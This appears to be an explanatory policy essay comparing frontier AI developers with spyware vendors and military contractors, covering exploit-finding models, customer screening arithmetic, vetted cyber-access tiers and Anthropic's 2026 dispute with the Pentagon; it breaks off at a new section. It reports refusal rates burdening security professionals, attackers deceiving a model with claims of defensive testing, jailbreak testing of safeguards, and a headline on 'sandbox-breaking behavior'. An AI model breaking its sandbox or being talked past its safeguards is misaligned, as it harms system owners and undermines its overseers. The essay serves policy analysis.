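# Where comparisons with spyware vendors and mercenaries fail for frontier AI developers

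## Why are AI developers compared with spyware vendors and mercenaries?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments buy from these companies and are also trying to work out how to regulate them. People who think about that problem often compare them with spyware vendors and military contractors, two older trades in which private firms sold states a power that states had mostly kept to themselves. Spyware vendors sell governments the means to break into phones and computers in secret. Military contractors sell armed, security or support services that soldiers would otherwise provide. Both trades have a much longer record of scandals, lawsuits and attempted rules than frontier AI does, so it is understandable that people look to them for lessons.

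### What a spyware vendor sells

The most notorious spyware product is Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Ronald Deibert founded the Citizen Lab, a digital security research group at the University of Toronto. In an essay on the Munk School website, he writes that a Pegasus operator gets the target's messages, calls, photos, documents and location, as well as control of the microphone and camera. Encrypted apps such as Signal and WhatsApp give no protection, because the spyware is on the phone and reads messages before they are encrypted or after they are decrypted. A decade ago, the target usually had to tap a malicious link first. Newer "zero-click" versions need no action from the target. They exploit zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about, and only a few vendors have the talent to keep finding good ones.

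NSO and many other leading Israeli vendors sell only to governments, according to Chin-Rothmann in *Cyber Mercenaries*, and an Israeli defence agency decides which foreign governments may buy. NSO says its product, Pegasus, helps the authorities catch criminals and terrorists. A Mexican minister said in 2021 that earlier administrations had signed contracts worth $61 million for Pegasus. Cheaper hack-for-hire outfits trick people out of their passwords and also work for private clients such as law firms.

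Korzak (2026), in *The Key Challenges of Governing Commercial Spyware*, cites a British intelligence assessment that more than 80 countries bought spyware in the decade before 2023. Deibert and Chin-Rothmann both repeat an estimate of about $12 billion a year for the industry's revenue, but Korzak treats the figure as unknown, noting that most vendors are obscure and many are privately held.

### Military contractors, and who counts as a mercenary

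Geneva Academy's *The Involvement of Mercenaries and Private Military Security Companies in Armed Conflicts* defines private military and security companies as businesses that give military or security assistance to states, companies or other organisations. Their work ranges from guarding buildings to fighting. Enrique Bernales Ballesteros, then the UN's special rapporteur on mercenaries, described the industry's growth in a 2003 report that the International Committee of the Red Cross reprints in its casebook. He had studied Executive Outcomes, which operated in Angola and Sierra Leone, and Sandline, which operated in Sierra Leone and Papua New Guinea. By 2003 he counted hundreds of newer firms on the same model, which could recruit easily because national armies had been cutting trained soldiers.

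The American firm Blackwater and Russia's Wagner Group later became widely known, though Wagner was never a clear example of a company. In a statement to the UN Human Rights Council, the EU (2025) groups Wagner with "unincorporated" security entities and calls it an armed group affiliated with Russia.

Journalists and politicians routinely call the staff of such firms mercenaries. In law almost none of them are. Article 47 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets six conditions:

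1. Someone recruited the person specially to fight in an armed conflict.
2. The person takes a direct part in the hostilities.
3. The person fights essentially for private gain, and a party to the conflict has promised pay substantially above what its own soldiers of similar rank and function receive.
4. The person is neither a national of a party to the conflict nor a resident of territory that a party controls.
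5. The person does not belong to the armed forces of a party.
6. No outside state has sent the person on official duty as a member of its armed forces.

A person must meet every condition to count as a mercenary, as the ICRC casebook stresses. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law adds that the definition applies only in international armed conflicts, which excludes civil wars. The nationality condition alone excludes many people. American, British, Canadian and Australian contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan came from countries that were parties to the fighting, and Global Challenges' *The Privatisation of War* (2019) concludes that Article 47 could not apply to them. A guard or mechanic who never fights fails the second condition. Someone hired for a standing job rather than for a particular war probably fails the first.

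Lorenz Rubner and Lisa Cohen, in Völkerrechtsblog's *(Don’t) Call ‘Em Mercenaries* (2022), find that typical employees of both Wagner and Blackwater fall outside the definition of a mercenary. They quote a common joke among lawyers about how easy the definition is to avoid.

The few people who legally qualify as mercenaries face narrower consequences than the word suggests. A captured mercenary has no right to prisoner-of-war status, so the captor may prosecute him merely for fighting, but he keeps basic guarantees such as a fair trial. Article 47 does not forbid states to hire mercenaries. A separate 1989 UN convention makes it an offence to recruit, use, finance or train them, but it repeats most of Article 47's conditions for who counts as a mercenary, and only 32 states had joined it by the start of 2010.

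Article 47 covers only individual people who fight, so a company cannot be a mercenary under it, whatever it sells. Rubner and Cohen would bring the law closer to ordinary speech by dropping the conditions on special recruitment, nationality and unusually high pay, but even their version requires a mercenary to take a direct part in hostilities. Calling a spyware firm or an AI developer a mercenary is therefore a figure of speech that mostly conveys disapproval. Some of the comparison's persuasive force comes from that disapproval and should be discounted.

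### What a frontier AI developer sells

A frontier AI developer sells access to a general-purpose model, which can draft letters, write software, translate, summarise documents and do many other tasks. Customers type requests into an app or connect their own software to the model through a programming interface. In the usual arrangement, called hosted access, the model stays on computers run by the developer or a cloud partner, so the developer can log what customers do and cut them off.

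Most of the AI developers' customers are not involved in warfare or surveillance. Privacy International's *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?*, published in March 2026, describes the developers as consumer-facing companies with users worldwide that increasingly also contract with militaries. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, dates one turning point to July 2025, when Anthropic became the first frontier developer authorised to run its models on classified US government networks. By early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful military purpose, but Anthropic refused to give up its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

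The other turning point was in capability. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, describes it as a general-purpose language model that autonomously found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony from the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the same class. It also maintains that these abilities continue a long trend rather than mark a sudden jump. If that is right, hacking skill comes with general improvement in the models, and other developers should expect their models to gain it too.

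### The case for the comparison

The two industries overlap most closely in finding zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the software's maker. When Google's analysts examined a Pegasus exploit that the Citizen Lab had found in 2021, they wrote that it offered capabilities "previously thought to be accessible to only a handful of nation states". Five years later, a general-purpose model can find flaws of the same kind, among many other things. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, a think tank that maps the spyware market, argue that the difficulty of finding such flaws had limited that market to some extent, and that this barrier is now weakening. On this view, an AI developer is more than loosely related to a spyware vendor, because it owns a system that can find the flaws the vendor needs and has most trouble getting.

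States want what all three industries have, which makes regulating them awkward. Korzak observes that in the spyware trade the same governments buy and use the product, host the vendors, license the exports and write the rules, and that these roles conflict. Something similar has already happened with AI. The US government pressed Anthropic for fewer restrictions on military use, and it also put temporary export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026. A regulator that is also an eager customer may be slow to regulate, or may regulate for reasons that have little to do with preventing abuse.

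Law has lagged behind all three industries. The mercenary treaties apply to almost none of the people they seem to describe. The most ambitious recent effort on spyware is the Pall Mall Process, which France and Britain started. Its main product so far is a voluntary code for states, dated April 2025. No treaty directly addresses companies that supply military AI.

Another difficulty is that the same tool can serve good and bad ends. Pegasus may well help the police catch murderers, but it was also found on the phone of Carine Kanimba around the time that Rwandan authorities lured her father, the dissident Paul Rusesabagina, onto a plane to Kigali and arrested him. Rwanda denies using Pegasus, and Deibert calls the evidence against it strong but circumstantial. Military contractors raise the same difficulty, and Bernales Ballesteros wanted rules that would clearly separate military consultancy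 from taking part in a war. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that the capabilities that let the AI model Mythos exploit software flaws can also be used to find and patch them.

Korzak argues that once states accept that spyware has legitimate uses, they can no longer simply ban it, and the debate shifts to what "responsible" use means, a term the Pall Mall code leaves open to interpretation. The same debate seems hard to avoid for AI, since a much larger share of its uses is legitimate.

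This case for the comparison is serious, but the shared features are broad. Companies that sell satellite images or make drones also have something states want, with good and bad uses and patchy legal oversight. That does not mean a policy that worked on satellite firms must work on the spyware vendor NSO. The resemblance is a good reason to study spyware vendors and mercenaries, but it does not by itself show which lessons from them will hold for AI developers.

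### Who draws the comparison, and what for

The comparisons began with spyware firms and military contractors. Deibert likens advanced spyware firms to soldiers of fortune because they sell without regard to their clients' politics, which he says is where the term "mercenary spyware" comes from. He also likens them to military contractors because their dealings with security agencies are secret and because they offer intelligence veterans a lucrative second career. He wants to show that an almost unregulated trade needs regulating. Citizen Lab's *Submission to the UN Working Group on the Use of Mercenaries* (2026) makes the comparison for the same reason, and calls on states to stop relying on private firms for digital operations. The campaign group Privacy International has a more technical aim. *PI's recommendations to amend draft instrument on private military and security companies* argues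 that firms providing surveillance services for security or military purposes already are private military and security companies, so a draft UN instrument should cover them.

In September 2026, the UN Working Group on mercenaries reported that mercenary groups use AI and other technologies for recruitment, surveillance and influence campaigns. According to *Expertos alertan sobre el creciente uso de tecnologías como la IA* (2026), a report in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, the working group urged technology companies to guarantee that nobody uses their products for unlawful surveillance, disinformation or selecting targets without human control. The group thus treated technology companies as suppliers to mercenaries rather than as mercenaries themselves.

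Two other pieces compare the industries directly. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) cites how spyware vendors got around export rules to argue that AI controls should be designed differently. In *Outsourcing Military AI to Private Tech Companies*, Mouratidi compares military-AI firms with military contractors and arms makers to identify what is legally new about the AI firms.

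Shalev Hulio, who co-founded the spyware vendor NSO, makes a commercial version of the argument. In TechRadar's *‘You want to control your own AI’*, he warns governments against depending on American developers, who might one day shut their model off. He has an obvious interest in saying so, since he now runs a company that sells AI to governments.

These purposes affect how far we should trust each comparison. Someone who wants to extend an existing rule to a new industry needs the two industries to be alike, so they will tend to stress the similarities. Mouratidi, by contrast, looked for differences and found some.

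### When a lesson transfers

A lesson from spyware or military contracting, stated in full, is that a measure worked or failed because of some condition. The lesson applies to AI developers only if that condition holds for them too. Identifying the condition is usually the hard part, because people tend to remember the measure and its result but forget what made the result possible.

The advice to name a spyware vendor so that its customers leave has some historical support. Researchers and journalists exposed FinFisher and Hacking Team, two of the early European vendors, and both have since gone out of business. NSO's valuation had reached $2 billion before a growing number of lawsuits damaged its finances. Korzak does not claim that exposure put FinFisher and Hacking Team out of business, but it's reasonable to guess that it hurt them.

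Even within the spyware trade, the advice is only partly right. The history suggests that naming a vendor can ruin it but doesn't end the market. Researchers found that Mexico kept using Pegasus after its government had publicly promised not to, although the president denied any use against journalists or opponents. Other vendors replaced those that closed.

Being publicly named could ruin a spyware vendor, most likely because its business depended on secrecy. The vendor had a limited number of clients who did not want anyone to know they were clients, and its product lost value once phone makers knew which flaws to patch and victims knew whom to sue. The lesson does not apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because they do not depend on that secrecy. The public already knows who they are, millions of people use their products openly, and Anthropic itself announced that its model could break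 into every major operating system.

Publicity might still discipline an AI developer in some other way, such as through the loss of ordinary subscribers or staff, but the fate of Hacking Team is not evidence either way. In AI, the use of a model is hidden more often than its seller is, including which agency runs it and on whom. Privacy International wants governments to disclose this information. Such a rule would depend instead on whether anyone outside the agency can find out when it has broken the rule.

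## What changes when the product is general-purpose and sold to everyone?

A spyware vendor learns a lot about a customer from the order alone. Pegasus has one function and NSO sells it only to governments, so the company knows before doing any checks that the buyer is a state that wants to read people's phones in secret. It doesn't know whether the phones will belong to drug traffickers or to journalists, which is what critics of the trade worry about. But it has only a few dozen customers to investigate, and much of the evidence is public, including whether a country has independent courts, whether it jails reporters, and whether researchers have already found spyware on its dissidents' phones.

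Advice on regulating spyware sales tends to depend on the seller being able to judge the buyer before the sale. That is feasible partly because spyware has few uses, so the seller already has a good idea of what the buyer wants to do. But opening an account with OpenAI or Anthropic reveals almost nothing about what the customer wants to do. More than a billion people a week use AI chatbots, and the same subscription serves a student writing an essay, a hospital's programmers and someone who wants to steal passwords.

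AI developers get some information that spyware vendors lack, or say they lack. Shires (2024), in *Principles for state approaches to commercial cyber intrusion capabilities*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, notes that many suppliers of hacking tools claim not to know what their customers do with them, and rarely have a reason to find out. An AI developer would struggle to claim this about models it hosts, because it can log every request. Its best evidence about a customer comes during use, rather than at the sale as it does for a spyware vendor. Whether evidence from use can replace evidence from the sale depends on how much a request reveals about the person who makes it.

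### Permission does not show up in the code

People who argue about hacking tools usually call them "dual use". Shires thinks the label is confusing because it covers both the contrast between military and civilian use and the contrast between legitimate and illegitimate use. People disagree widely about which uses are legitimate. For example, a government's critics may call an operation a malicious hack when the government calls it lawful intelligence work.

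He proposes a different distinction, based on permission. Intrusion is *permissioned* if the user, owner or operator of the device or network has agreed to it. The standard case is a company that hires testers to break into its own systems. Intrusion is *unpermissioned* if at least one of those permissions is missing. The term doesn't imply wrongdoing, since it covers police who hack a child abuser's computer for evidence, even with a judge's warrant, as well as ransomware gangs and governments that spy on journalists. The distinction is meant to keep rules aimed at unpermissioned intrusion from damaging permissioned work, which nearly everyone wants more of. The definitions can overlap, because if an employer agrees to a test of a work phone but the employee who carries it does not, the test seems to count as both.

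NSO's customers never have the device owner's permission when they spy with Pegasus, but some users of an AI model have permission to look for flaws in a system and others don't. What they type often doesn't show which, because permission depends on the user's relationship with the system's owner, which isn't recorded in the system's software. For example, an engineer who maintains a web server might give a model the server's source code and ask for errors that an outsider could exploit. A person planning to break into the server would ask for the same thing, and the correct answer to both would be identical.

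Defenders and attackers do the same work until late in the process. Defenders often need a working exploit too, because it proves that a flaw is serious enough to fix first. Their work differs only when the defender writes a patch and the attacker targets a machine without authorization, and by then the model may no longer be involved.

An example in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows that the wording of a request may not reveal whether its purpose is harmful. The request is for a Mac program that gets past the prompts of Keychain, Apple's password store, and decrypts the cookies that keep a Chrome user logged in to websites. A thief could use such a program to take over someone's accounts, and a tester working for a bank might use it to find out whether a thief could do that to the bank's staff. Given the same wording, three combinations of model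 and access level refuse the request, and a fourth, open only to approved security teams, complies.

Asking users whether they have permission helps only if they answer honestly. The hackers who used Claude for an espionage campaign in 2025 told it they were doing defensive testing.

### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. A spyware vendor reviews 60 state customers, of which 18 are abusive. The vendor correctly classifies 80% of the abusive states and 80% of the acceptable ones. An AI developer screens 1.2 billion users, of whom 1 in 100,000 is malicious. Its screen is far more accurate than the vendor's review, catching 99% of the malicious users and wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the others.

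| | Spyware vendor | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 60 | 1.2 billion |
| Abusive or malicious | 18 | 12,000 |
| Of these, flagged | 14.4 | 11,880 |
| Of these, missed | 3.6 | 120 |
| Innocent but flagged | 8.4 | about 1.2 million |
| Share of flagged customers who are abusive | about 63% | about 1% |

When a spyware vendor's review flags a state, the suspicion is more likely right than wrong. An AI developer's screen has a much lower error rate, but a user it flags is still almost certainly innocent.

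The odds that a flagged customer is abusive equal the odds before screening, multiplied by the share of abusers flagged and divided by the share of innocent customers flagged. The vendor starts at 18 to 42, or about 0.43. Its review multiplies that by 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4, giving odds of about 1.7, which is a 63% probability. The developer's screen multiplies the odds by much more, 0.99 ÷ 0.001, or 990, but because they start at roughly 1 to 100,000, they reach only about 1 to 100. To match the vendor, the developer would have to multiply its starting odds by about 171,000, which means wrongly flagging no more than about one innocent user in 173,000 while still catching 99% of abusers.

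Even so, spyware reviews aren't safe. The vendor in the example still sells to three or four abusive states, each of which can spy on many people. It has a motive to approve buyers it should reject, since it loses a contract with every rejection. The 99% figure is also optimistic for the developer, because malicious users will try to look innocent.

### What this does to "know your customer" rules

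"Know your customer" rules come from banking. Banks must establish who their clients are and watch their accounts for signs of money laundering. A similar rule suits spyware vendors reasonably well, because a customer's identity is most of what a vendor needs to know. If the buyer is the interior ministry of a country that jails reporters, the vendor can make a decent guess about how it will use the spyware.

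An identity check on an ordinary AI user establishes that the account belongs to a real person, but not what that person wants to do with it. The check still makes it harder for a banned user to return under a new name, gives the police a name if something goes wrong, and may deter casual offenders. It would do less against a foreign intelligence service, which can set up a front company with genuine papers.

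A developer could also review the flagged accounts by hand. At ten minutes each, the 1.2 million flagged accounts in the example would take about 200,000 hours, or a hundred people working for a year. A large AI company could afford that once. If the same number of flags came in every week, it would need about 5,000 reviewers. The filter failed because the engineer's request and the intruder's look alike, and the reviewers would have the same problem.

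How much a 1% hit rate matters depends on what happens to the people flagged. Closing a hundred accounts to stop one attacker is hard to defend, but giving all hundred users a somewhat weaker answer is easier to accept. Anthropic chose something close to weaker answers when it first put a model with Mythos's abilities on general sale.

### Screening requests instead of people

That model was Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Separate AI systems called classifiers check each request to it. If a request appears to concern hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions and admits that some of the requests the classifiers catch are harmless. This rate is much higher than the 0.1% in the worked example, but Anthropic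 can tolerate it because the effect on the user is mild.

This kind of screening restricts a type of task for everybody, without trying to guess who is malicious. The great majority of users never ask for an exploit, so they don't come under suspicion. The restriction mainly burdens security professionals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them were getting high refusal rates across the leading models.

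The developers have been trying to reduce that burden. Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, than with the previous version, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says its safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks) are as robust as before. The drop in blocks can't confirm this by itself, because blocks would also fall if more attackers were getting through.

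OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model refuses a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk, and that its monitoring of those users takes in more context. A request for a port scan reveals little on its own but is more suspicious after a week of questions about one hospital. Anthropic likewise keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days by default, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

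Screening a narrower group can recover the lost reliability. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that only 2 million of the 1.2 billion users in the worked example ever ask for help with exploits, and that 10,000 of the 12,000 malicious users are among them. One in 200 of this group would be malicious, compared with one in 100,000 of all users. If the screen stayed as accurate as before, about 83% of the people it flagged would be malicious, a higher share than for the spyware vendor.

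The screen would probably be less accurate on a narrower pool of users. It looked good on the original pool because nearly all the innocent users were asking for recipes and essays, which are easy to tell from exploits. The innocent users who remain are security engineers, who ask for the same things as attackers. If the screen caught 80% of the malicious users in this group and wrongly flagged 20% of the others, only about 2% of those flagged would be malicious. Narrowing the pool therefore achieves little unless the developer also has evidence from outside the request. It can get that evidence through vetted access, which means blocking the riskiest tasks by default and asking people who need them to prove who they are and what they do.

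### Project Glasswing and the two versions of one model

Anthropic first used vetted access for a whole model with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. Instead of putting the model on sale, it gave access to a group of partners under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could look for flaws in important software before attackers had comparable tools. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) described Mythos at the time as similar to its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic held it back because of one group of its skills. In its launch statement, quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, the company described finding and exploiting flaws as a single ability in which AI can now beat almost any human.

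Project Glasswing began with about 50 partners, which had found more than 10,000 serious or critical flaws by the time Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June. The new organisations are based in more than 15 countries, and many work in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company chooses partners because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. It estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

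A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. They are the same model, but Mythos 5 lacks Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic says the two perform effectively the same in the more than 95% of Fable sessions where no classifier is triggered. Both also have the same price, so an approved customer pays nothing extra for the dangerous abilities. A US export-control order soon took both models offline, but Poireault (2026) reported their return on 1 July in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

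Applications are now open well beyond the original partners. Since October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real. Individuals can apply with a government photo ID, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- **Red Team Access** covers writing exploits and attacking systems with their owners' authorisation. Only organisations can apply, and each may have up to 75 approved users. They have to run background checks on staff and supply evidence of their record, such as a testing accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw.
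- **Specialized Access** is for testing systems such as power grids and the networks banks use to transfer money. Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government and allows up to 25 users.

Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's large business customers can also use Mythos 5.2 without joining the verification programme, by having it scan their code through a product called Claude Security. They get the model's findings about their own software but not general access to the model.

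### The limits on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's equivalent programme is called Daybreak. In August 2026 the company split it into two tiers, Blue for most defenders and Red for teams whose work includes developing exploits, and released a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to the Red tier. OpenAI then tested how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or getting around a login. The public version of its main model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them. Blue access removes the external filters, but it raised the figure only to 2.0% because the model was also trained to refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. OpenAI designed and ran this test itself, but the gap is large enough to show that approval for the Red tier makes a practical difference.

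Astra, which came next, was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working exploits for them without human help. At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities. Ordinary customers soon got a restricted version, which Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported would reach paying ChatGPT users within days of the launch on 3 September. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the public version reviews code for security and writes patches, but refuses to write an exploit that demonstrates a flaw.

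OpenAI had planned to widen access through the Blue tier, but by the end of November 2026 it had done so only in part. A Blue user could have Astra's ordinary safeguards relaxed only inside an organisation that OpenAI had also approved for Red. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra required Red approval outright. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model released in November, required a separate approval as well as Red.

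### Does vetted access make a developer resemble a spyware vendor?

The comparison with spyware vendors does hold in some ways for Anthropic's Red Team Access tier. Applying for it reveals an intention, much as buying Pegasus does. The developer is judging a limited list of known customers who want a dangerous ability, so customer checks become useful again. The product is also offensive, since Anthropic's description of the tier includes building attack tools.

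States are also involved as both users and reviewers. Government red teams can apply to Anthropic, and OpenAI has a separate application process for governments. Fortune (2026) reported that the first testers of Astra's full cyber abilities included the US government, and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations in the group. The US government's part in reviewing Anthropic's top tier resembles the role of the Israeli defence agency that decides which governments may buy Pegasus.

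Most buyers, however, want to protect something they own. Glasswing's partners maintain software that attackers would like to break into, so they benefit when someone finds and fixes a flaw. OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems that the customer owns or has explicit authorisation to test, and bans reselling access. By default, Anthropic approves customers only for work on their own organisation's systems and for independent research under bug bounty rules. In Chatham House's terms, these customers are in a different market from Pegasus's, and Shires wants states to keep the two markets as far apart as they can.

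The permission test has a weakness, though, because permission to test one device can expose a flaw that exists in every copy of its software. A researcher may legitimately take apart her own phone, and an exploit that works on it will often work on other phones of the same model. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber found at least five flaws in a popular mobile operating system, including a chain of them that could give an untrusted app wider control of the phone. Such a chain would be useful to a spyware vendor. A government team could also find one while following every rule about permission, then pass it to colleagues who break into phones.

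Much therefore depends on what the finder does with a flaw. A spyware vendor has to keep its flaws secret so that phone makers don't fix them. OpenAI is reporting the mobile flaws so that they can be fixed, and Google has already repaired a serious one that the same model found in Chrome. Each repair leaves spyware vendors with one fewer flaw to use. A developer can choose to report the flaws it finds itself, but it has less control over those its customers find. It may see in its logs that a customer discovered something and never learn what the customer did with it.

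Frontier AI developers also publish far more about what they sell than spyware vendors do. Anthropic released a 244-page account of Mythos Preview's abilities and risks while the model was not on sale, which *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes as a first for the company. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* links to a similar document for that model. The UK's AI Security Institute and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. Many of the published scores come from the companies' own tests, and some can't be compared fairly. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* notes that each company's scores on one cybersecurity benchmark come from different tasks. Still, outsiders know roughly what these models can do, whereas to learn what Pegasus could do they had to find it on a victim's phone and take it apart.

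The public version is a more ambiguous difference, because it lets anyone examine most of what the model does but also creates a risk that spyware vendors don't have. Fable and Mythos are one model, so a reliable jailbreak (a way past the safeguards) would give any Fable user much of what Anthropic reserves for approved customers. Before Fable 5's launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a jailbreak that would work on any request and found none, although Anthropic says the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. The company doubts that anyone can rule out such jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch them before people use them on a large scale.

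Vetted access also becomes harder to run well as it grows. A spyware vendor can spend months on each of its few dozen customers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports OpenAI's statement that thousands of security professionals already take part in Daybreak. It also reports complaints from researchers that the Blue tier's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use freely downloadable models with the safeguards stripped out. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the strongest cyber tools. It also predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. Both expectations push the developers to approve more people faster. With very few bad applicants among hundreds of thousands,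 most of the people a reviewer turned away would again be innocent.

The comparison with spyware is strongest when frontier AI developers give access to government agencies whose job includes breaking into other people's systems, which is a small part of their business. Customers such as hospital networks and browser makers already have every reason to use the product defensively, but when an intelligence agency promises to do so, outsiders have little means of checking.

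## Who has the upper hand when the firm is large and does not live on state contracts?

Governments that want to discipline a spyware vendor start with a large advantage because they are nearly all of its customers. If states stop buying from NSO, it can't sell to the public instead. It also depends on suppliers and lenders who care what Washington thinks of their clients. A military contractor that earns most of its income from one government is in much the same position. Dependence doesn't guarantee obedience, as Wagner's mutiny against Russia's military leadership showed in 2023, but it gives the state an easy way to hurt the firm.

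### What the Entity List did to NSO

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List, saying that foreign governments had used the company's tools against journalists, activists and embassy workers, among others. The listing stopped American firms from selling computers, software and other technology to NSO without a licence, which Commerce would normally refuse. It didn't fine NSO or forbid anyone to buy Pegasus.

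NSO was in a poor position to absorb this because it owed about $500 million, largely from a 2019 buyout. Within weeks the credit-rating agency Moody's downgraded the company and warned that it might default. NSO's newly named chief executive resigned before taking over. In 2022 the American defence company L3Harris discussed buying NSO's technology, but the talks collapsed after the White House objected. That August Shalev Hulio stepped down as chief executive and the company cut about 100 of its roughly 700 staff.

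NSO also changed hands twice. In 2023 its lenders foreclosed on its parent company, and control passed to Omri Lavie, another of its founders. In October 2025 NSO confirmed that a group of American investors, led by the film producer Robert Simonds, had bought a controlling stake. The reported price was tens of millions of dollars, though NSO had once been valued at $2 billion. Despite its new American owners, NSO was still blacklisted on the Entity List at the start of 2026.

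The listing doesn't explain all of that decline. NSO was already in debt, WhatsApp had been suing it since 2019, and Apple sued a few weeks after the listing. NSO also kept selling Pegasus throughout. Still, a decision that required almost nothing of the US government frightened lenders and helped drive away buyers, because NSO was in debt, had few possible customers, and needed American technology.

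### What the Pentagon's money was worth to Anthropic

Anthropic had much less to lose from a cancelled contract. Its July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, was worth up to $200 million over two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By February 2026 Anthropic put its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, at $14 billion. Even the full $200 million would have come to $100 million a year, or about 0.7% of that revenue.

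That figure counts only what the department would pay Anthropic directly. Defence contractors also build Claude into products they sell to the government, and many of Anthropic's ordinary business customers do some military work. The government could therefore do much more damage by telling other companies to stop buying from Anthropic, as it tried to do in February 2026, than by cancelling its own contract.

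### The dispute, up to the two designations

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic had loosened its usual rules for them, and the department could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations. The terms had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While those exclusions were in force, the department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

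In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a wider deployment, and the department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that the people who wrote existing surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI.

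Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. If Anthropic refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier's products from specified government systems and contracts. Or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president compel companies to supply what national defence requires.

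Anthropic refused on 26 February. In a statement quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, it called the two threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated the company as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to security. This is a strong legal point, but both threats could come from the same worry, since the more the military needs Claude, the more it has to fear from a supplier who can limit what Claude does.

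The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving some, such as the Department of War, six months to phase them out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

Taken literally, Hegseth's order could have cut Anthropic off from its suppliers much faster than the Entity List did with NSO. Amazon and Google sell cloud services to the military and also supply computers on which Claude runs. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that if all the measures stood, they could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It had a reason to give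 a high estimate, but even a $2 billion loss would be twenty times the most that the July 2025 agreement could bring in per year.

On 3 March Hegseth made the designation formal under two statutes, while contract talks were still going on. The next morning, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft and wrote "I think we are very close here".

### Two statutes, two results

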